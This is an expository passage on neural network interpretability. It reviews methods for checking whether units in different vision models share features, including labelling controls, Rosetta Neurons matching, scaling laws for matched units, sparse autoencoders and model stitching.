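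La Rosa and Gilpin ran part of this test on a single classifier. They replaced human masks with masks from CAT-Seg, and many of the labels changed. They also tried five open-vocabulary segmentation models. In the highest activation range, the average IoU was between 0.064 and 0.082 for these models and 0.070 for human masks. This comparison of scores doesn't show whether the labels agree, because two segmentation models can produce equally high scores for different words.

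The second model should also have different training images and a different internal network. OpenSeed and the fixed-list model share both, so they might well make the same mistakes.

Changing the vocabulary tests whether units in the two models share a label only because the list of labels is short. If we replace "tree" with "trunk", "branch" and "leaves", the two tree units that never fire together should get different labels, while two units that respond to the same parts of trees should still share a label.

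La Rosa and Gilpin also tested a longer list, again on classifiers, and reported only scores. When they used 847 classes for ADE20K instead of the standard list, the average IoU in the highest range rose from 0.079 to 0.103 with CAT-Seg masks. The test with the longer list used only 50 units rather than 512, but this probably explains little of the rise, because the fixed-list model, whose vocabulary stayed the same, rose only from 0.065 to 0.071. A longer list therefore seems to give many units a better match, which suggests that some of their labels on the shorter list were only the nearest available words.

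Untrained networks show how much agreement the labelling tool produces on its own. Bau and colleagues included one, an AlexNet with random weights, in their 2017 tests. La Rosa and colleagues found that untrained networks get the same few default formulas in every activation range, so two of them would share many labels without having learned anything.

Default formulas also appear in parts of trained networks. They dominate the lowest activation range of a ResNet-18. In a DenseNet-161 layer whose values can be negative, the activations near zero fall in the middle range, and 95% of the formulas there are default ones. The two networks share these labels because neither responds to anything specific in the range where the labels appear. The source of the masks also affects which default appears. In La Rosa and Gilpin's experiment, labels in the lowest range tended to be "building" with human-annotated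 masks and "person" with masks from CAT-Seg.

This control doesn't work as it stands for a generator, because an untrained generator produces no recognisable objects to label. We could instead rotate the units of one layer, as in the AlexNet experiment, and undo the rotation before the next layer so that the pictures stay the same. If the rotated units shared as many labels with the classifier as the original units do, we could learn little about single units from the agreement.

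The last control shuffles the masks, so that the method compares a unit's activity on one picture with the concept mask of another. This keeps the size, frequency and usual position of every concept but breaks the link with what the unit responded to. The unit that fires only near the top of the picture would still get the label "ceiling", which would show that the label is an effect of position.

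Most other labels should disappear after shuffling, because two unrelated masks have an IoU of at most 0.01 with the top 1% threshold. But a label that disappears could still be only the closest available word. The mirror unit from the earlier example would lose the label "painting", just as a real painting unit would. Shuffling can therefore rule out chance and position as the source of an agreement, but the other tests are needed to check for mask errors and vocabulary gaps.

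## Matching units across models without labels

Researchers can also compare two networks without labeling their units. They run the same images through both and check whether a unit in one is active in the same places as a unit in the other. This needs no concept vocabulary, segmentation model or activation threshold, so none of these can create a false agreement.

### The Rosetta Neurons method

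Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for matching units in eight models. Five of them take images as input: a ResNet-50 trained on class labels, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained without labels by a method named DINO, a model named MAE that learned to fill in hidden parts of images, and a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on images with text. The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, are GANs. The method has six steps:

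1. Generate 1,600 images with a GAN and store the activation maps of all its units.
2. Run these images through one of the other models and store its activation maps, from every layer.
3. For every pair of units, enlarge the smaller map to the size of the larger one and compute the correlation over all images and positions.
4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the five units in its own model that correlate best with the other.
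5. To compare several image models, keep only the GAN units that have a match in each of them.
6. Match the GAN with itself in the same way, and group units that turn out to be near-duplicates.

The third step uses Pearson correlation. If $a_{i,x}$ and $b_{i,x}$ are the two units' activations at position $x$ of image $i$, and there are $N$ such values for each unit, then

$$r = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i,x} \frac{a_{i,x} - \mu_a}{\sigma_a} \cdot \frac{b_{i,x} - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

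where $\mu$ is a unit's mean and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation means that a unit with generally large values has no advantage.

A typical run produced about 50 groups. For pictures of a tench, a kind of fish, these included the fish and the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it, but also contours, shading and skin tone. A list of objects wouldn't include contours or shading. Each run used a narrow set of images, such as one ImageNet class or only cats, so these groups don't cover everything the models share.

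The method can't match two GANs directly because it is hard to make both generate the same picture. It also failed on diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many steps. *Rosetta Neurons* suggests that the noisy image at each step affects the result more than any single unit does.

A matched pair of units, one in StyleGAN-XL and one in DINO, seemed to respond to dogs' tongues, but both also fired where a tongue would usually be on a dog whose tongue wasn't visible. The units do match, but "tongue" is a poor description of what they both respond to.

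### Matched units in larger models

In their June 2026 follow-up, Dravid and colleagues asked how the number of matches changes with model size. They used diffusion models that generate a picture in one step, which may avoid the earlier problem, and compared them with image models from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families. The models had 80 million to 5 billion parameters, or about 40,000 to 600,000 units. They also used a stricter matching rule, under which two units matched only if each was the other's single nearest neighbour.

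The number of matched units $R$ followed a power law in the number of units $x$:

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

Since the exponent is below 1, larger models have more matched units, but these are a smaller fraction of the total. The next table shows the effect of a 15-fold increase in units, roughly the range of the study.

| Exponent | Growth in matched units | Matched fraction, compared with the smallest model |
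|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 times | 26% |
| 0.6 | 5.1 times | 34% |
| 0.7 | 6.7 times | 44% |

The curves fit the data very closely, but each vision curve has only three to five points. One family of diffusion models supplies the three smaller sizes and two other families supply the largest, so the diffusion models differ in more than size.

Dravid and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate experiment on language models. They compared two training runs of the same Pythia model at each of five sizes, with the same data and training method. About 17% of the units had a match in the smallest model and 5% in the largest. The decline therefore doesn't depend on changes in the model family, at least for language. The decline isn't universal in vision, because DINOv3 showed no clear trend. DINOv3's training includes extra constraints on the network's internal activations, which may organise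 the units differently.

Two controls tested whether the matching rule creates the trend. In the first, untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with size. In the second, Dravid and colleagues shuffled one trained model's activations, so that each value was compared with one from a random image and position in the other model. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, so nearly all the matches depend on both models receiving the same input.

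The shuffling also removes any effect of position. Two units that both fire near the top of every picture would match in the real data but not after shuffling, so they would count as a genuine match. Shuffling the images while keeping positions fixed would test for this.

### Are the matched units easier to interpret?

Dravid and colleagues also found that matched units become more selective as models grow. For each unit, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated it most, along with the unit's activation maps, and asked whether one visual feature explained all 20. The share of units for which GPT-5.4 answered yes rose with model size among matched units and fell among unmatched ones.

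Like showing human raters a unit's top images, this test can't detect weaker responses to something else. Dravid and colleagues checked the judge by having it predict which of ten new images would activate a unit, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But five of the images were among those that activated the unit most strongly and the other five came from the bottom half, so the check also left out moderate responses.

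Excess kurtosis is a second measure that does not use the judge. It is high when a unit's activation is usually near its average and occasionally far from it, as we would expect of a unit that responds to one rare thing. It rose with size among matched OpenCLIP units and stayed flat or fell slightly among the rest. This supports the finding, although a unit that responds to two rare things would also have high kurtosis.

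The study explains both trends with a model based on superposition, in which only the most useful features get a unit nearly to themselves. Suppose a feature accounts for $s$ times as much of a unit's variation as everything else combined, and $s'$ times as much in the other network. The expected correlation between the two units is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s')}}$$

The correlation is 0.9 if both ratios are 9 and 0.5 if both are 1. Units with one dominant feature are therefore easier to match. If the importance of features falls with their rank as $\text{rank}^{-\beta}$, the number of such units grows as $x^{1/\beta}$. The observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between 1.4 and 2, but nobody measured $\beta$ independently, so the fit only weakly supports the theory. The theory also assumes the kind of mixing that Cammarata disputes.

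### What a high correlation depends on

Matching units across models doesn't require labels, but the results still depend on the images. Suppose snow is the only white thing in a set of pictures. The activations of a unit that responds to snow and a unit that responds to anything white would correlate almost perfectly. We could tell the two units apart only by adding pictures of other white things, such as walls.

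The generator limits the images further. A classifier's airplane unit has no match if the generator makes only pictures of kitchens, even when both networks could have learned about airplanes from other pictures. Generated pictures may also contain flaws that both models respond to.

A diffusion model's activations exist only while it is making a picture, so Dravid and colleagues had to use generated images to match its units. To see how much this matters, they matched OpenCLIP with DINOv2 on both real and generated images. With 25,000 to 50,000 images, the generated set gave about 93% as many matches as the real set, and the two sets of matches had an IoU of about 0.8. About 86 of every 100 matches on real images therefore also appeared on generated ones. This is fairly reassuring about realism, but it is little evidence of how matches would change with different subject matter, which changed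 many labels when Ramaswamy and colleagues switched image collections.

Being nearest neighbours is also only a relative standard, and neither study requires a minimum correlation. If a unit's best partner has a correlation of 0.1 with it, and the partner has no better option, the two count as a match. In fact, mutual nearest neighbours can be common even among random numbers. Imagine a table of independent random scores between $n$ units in one model and $n$ in another. A score is the highest in both its row and its column with probability $1/(2n-1)$, and there are $n^2$ scores, so the expected number of matches is

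$$\frac{n^2}{2n-1} \approx \frac{n}{2}$$

By simple arithmetic, about half of the units would have a match by chance. The shuffled networks had far fewer, probably because real units are not independent and a few of them are the nearest neighbours of many others. We therefore can't calculate the chance level by arithmetic alone, and each comparison needs its own shuffled control. Publishing the correlation of every matched pair would also help.

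The strict rule can also miss good matches. If a generator has 65 sofa units and a classifier has one, at most one pair can count, even if all 65 correlate with the classifier's unit at 0.8. A growing number of near-duplicates might explain part of the falling fraction of matched units in larger models. But when Dravid and colleagues accepted more neighbours, the number of pairs rose while the exponents stayed in a narrow range, which makes this explanation less likely.

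Matching several models through one generator adds another weak point. Suppose two image units each have a correlation of 0.7 with the same GAN unit. The lowest correlation they can have with each other is

$$0.7 \times 0.7 - \sqrt{(1 - 0.7^2)(1 - 0.7^2)} = -0.02$$

Two image units could both be matched to the same GAN unit without being related to each other. If each has a correlation of 0.9 with the GAN unit, however, their correlation with each other must be at least 0.62. Researchers can easily check whether the image units are related by correlating them directly.

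### Features shared by groups of units

A network can represent a feature without having a unit that matches it, because the feature may be spread over several units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out how much this lowers the correlation. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature, and its best match in the other network mixes $n$ independent features equally, their correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$. With three features, the correlation is only 0.58, even though both networks represent the same feature.

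Longon and colleagues confirmed that this happens in small artificial networks with 64 known features and only 8, 16 or 32 units. Two networks trained from different random starting weights represented many of the same features but distributed them differently across their units, and almost every unit's best matching score was below 0.5. They then used sparse autoencoders to separate the features. This raised the matching score considerably for the networks with 16 and 32 units but lowered it for those with 8, which had fewer features in common.

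The same step improved matching between two ResNet-50s in a deep layer but worsened it in a middle layer. It improved matching in both layers of a vision transformer. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may construct new features instead of recovering those the networks use, so the higher scores do not prove that the networks have the same features.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) goes further and learns a single set of 6,144 features shared by DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Each training step converts one model's activations into a few active features, then uses these to reconstruct the activations of all three models. A feature is therefore most useful if it means the same thing in every model.

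More than 1,000 features were active about equally often in the three models. This could happen even if they were active on different images, so Thasarathan and colleagues also measured how often a feature active in one model was active at the same place in the other two. The average was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for the vision transformer and 34% for SigLIP. For roughly the 100 most important features, it was between 50% and 80%.

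They also report that the features active together most often tend to be the most important, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation is automatic, because their measure of importance depends on a feature's average activation. A feature that is active more often usually has a higher average and more chances to coincide across models.

The shared list of features raises the same question as a shared segmentation model, because the training rewards features that work for all three models. Thasarathan and colleagues compared the shared list with separate lists trained on each model and found a close counterpart for only 38% of the features in the vision transformer, 26% in DINOv2 and 23% in SigLIP. They conclude that joint training finds shared features that separate training misses, but it may also create some of them. Training two separate lists on the same model would show how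 much lists differ even without joint training.

The method can still reveal differences between models, which are harder to attribute to the shared training. Some features were active only in DINOv2, including features for lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes viewed at an angle and the corners of box-shaped objects. Few concept vocabularies would include these.

A third approach extracts features from each model separately and tests whether the other model contains them. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) cut images of one class into patches and summarise a layer's activations as combinations of ten concepts. They then train a linear model to predict each concept's strength from the other network's activations. A high correlation between predicted and actual strengths means the other network has the information,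 even if no single unit represents it.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested this on a case with a known answer. They trained one network on bird photographs in which a pink square appeared on 70% of the pictures of common eiders, so the square helped to identify that species. They trained a second network on photographs in which the square appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it did not help to identify any of them. The second network's activations could not predict the first network's pink-square concept, with a similarity near zero, although they predicted two other concepts well.

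Between ordinary networks trained on ImageNet, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6, but some concepts that mattered to one network's decisions had low similarity. For example, a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. Predictions of this concept from a small vision transformer were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people around gym equipment.

### Do matched units do the same work?

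Two units can have the same activity for different reasons. One car unit might receive input from wheel and windscreen units, while another relies on the shape of the whole car. Their activity would correlate on ordinary photographs, but a car with its wheels hidden might activate only the second. Similarly, two dog units could correlate on the probing images even if one is suppressed by a breed that those images don't include.

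A direct test is to compare the units' incoming weights. This is simple in the first layer, where the weights apply to pixels, and in the artificial networks of Longon and colleagues, where they apply to known features. In deeper layers we must first match the units of the previous layer, because their numbering is arbitrary in each network, and any errors in that matching carry over into the weight comparison. The comparison makes little sense between a classifier and a generator, because only the generator's units act before the picture exists.

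Model stitching instead tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers take the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, and train only a small layer to connect them. If the combined network still classifies images well, the two networks seem compatible.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together networks with very different biases and networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data. They even stitched clustered random noise into an image classifier. This probably works because the later layers need only a few well-separated groups of activations, and the connecting layer can assign each group to the right class. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) reports that stitching trained only on accuracy can rate a different layer as more similar to a given layer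 than that layer is to itself. It recommends training the connecting layer to reproduce the second network's own activations. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) adds that stitching works in only one direction and can use information that has no effect on the first network's output.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter stitching test. They start with random noise and adjust it until the first network represents it almost exactly like a real photograph. The second network may represent the two images quite differently if it relies on other information. They train the connecting layer on these artificial images and test it on real ones, so pairs of networks that ignore different things should do worse. On this test, ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial attacks looked less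 similar than earlier stitching studies suggested.

Stitching tests a whole layer, so even a good result doesn't show that the two units in a particular matched pair have the same function. The replacement test by Kondapaneni and colleagues examines one concept at a time. They replace the concept's strength with the value predicted from the other network, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Poor predictions changed the answers when the concept was important but had little effect otherwise. The same test could work for matched units if researchers rescaled one unit's activation map and put it in place of its partner's.

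*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) used matched units to edit generated pictures. It lowered the activation maps of one or two units in a GAN, then searched for a new input to the generator that would produce the lowered maps. The paper explains that overwriting units directly caused visible flaws in large GANs. The edits emptied a glass of beer and removed food from a plate. But a new input can change every other unit too, so the edits don't show that the matched units themselves produce the beer or the food.

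The clearest ablation of matched units comes from a language model. Dravid and colleagues switched off the 2,672 matched units in Pythia-160M, about 7% of the total, and the model's predictions became much worse. Switching off the same number of unmatched units from the same layers harmed predictions much less. This shows that the matched units are important as a group, but not that each has the same function as the unit it was matched with.

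A stronger test would intervene on both units in a matched pair. Suppose a unit in a generator of church images matches a unit in a scene classifier, and both are active on trees. Switching off the generator's unit should remove trees from the generated images, and switching off the classifier's unit should weaken the effect of trees on its answer. Each result needs a comparison with the effect of switching off an unmatched unit that is about equally active. If only the generated trees change, the classifier may not use its unit for information about trees, even though the unit responds to them.

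### Naming the pairs afterwards

Labels are still useful for describing units once they have been matched. Researchers could match units on one set of images, discard pairs with low correlations, and then use the same concept masks to label both units in each remaining pair on a second set. A shared label would then describe an agreement that they had already measured without labels.

Matching units without labels would remove some of the false agreements that a shared segmentation model can cause. The mirror unit and the screen unit that were both labelled "painting" fire in different places, so their activations would have a low correlation. The two window-blind units labelled "curtain" would still match, because only their label is wrong.

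Matched pairs could also help measure how reliable the labels are. Suppose 100 pairs have correlations above 0.9, but only 70 have the same label on both units. Since the units in each pair behave almost identically on these images, most of the 30 disagreements probably come from the labelling procedure, for example because two concepts have nearly the same IoU. The 70 agreements could still include shared mistakes, so the disagreements would give a lower limit on the error rate.

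A model that handles images and text can describe patterns that have no word in the vocabulary. GPT-5.4 did this for the units it judged in the scaling study. Kondapaneni and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o two collages for the barbell concept, one with the pictures that best represented it and one with pictures where the other network's prediction was too high. It described people lifting weights in the first and mostly equipment in the second, much as a person had. Images where two units disagree are a good addition to their top images, because the top images may look the same even when the units respond differently to everything else.
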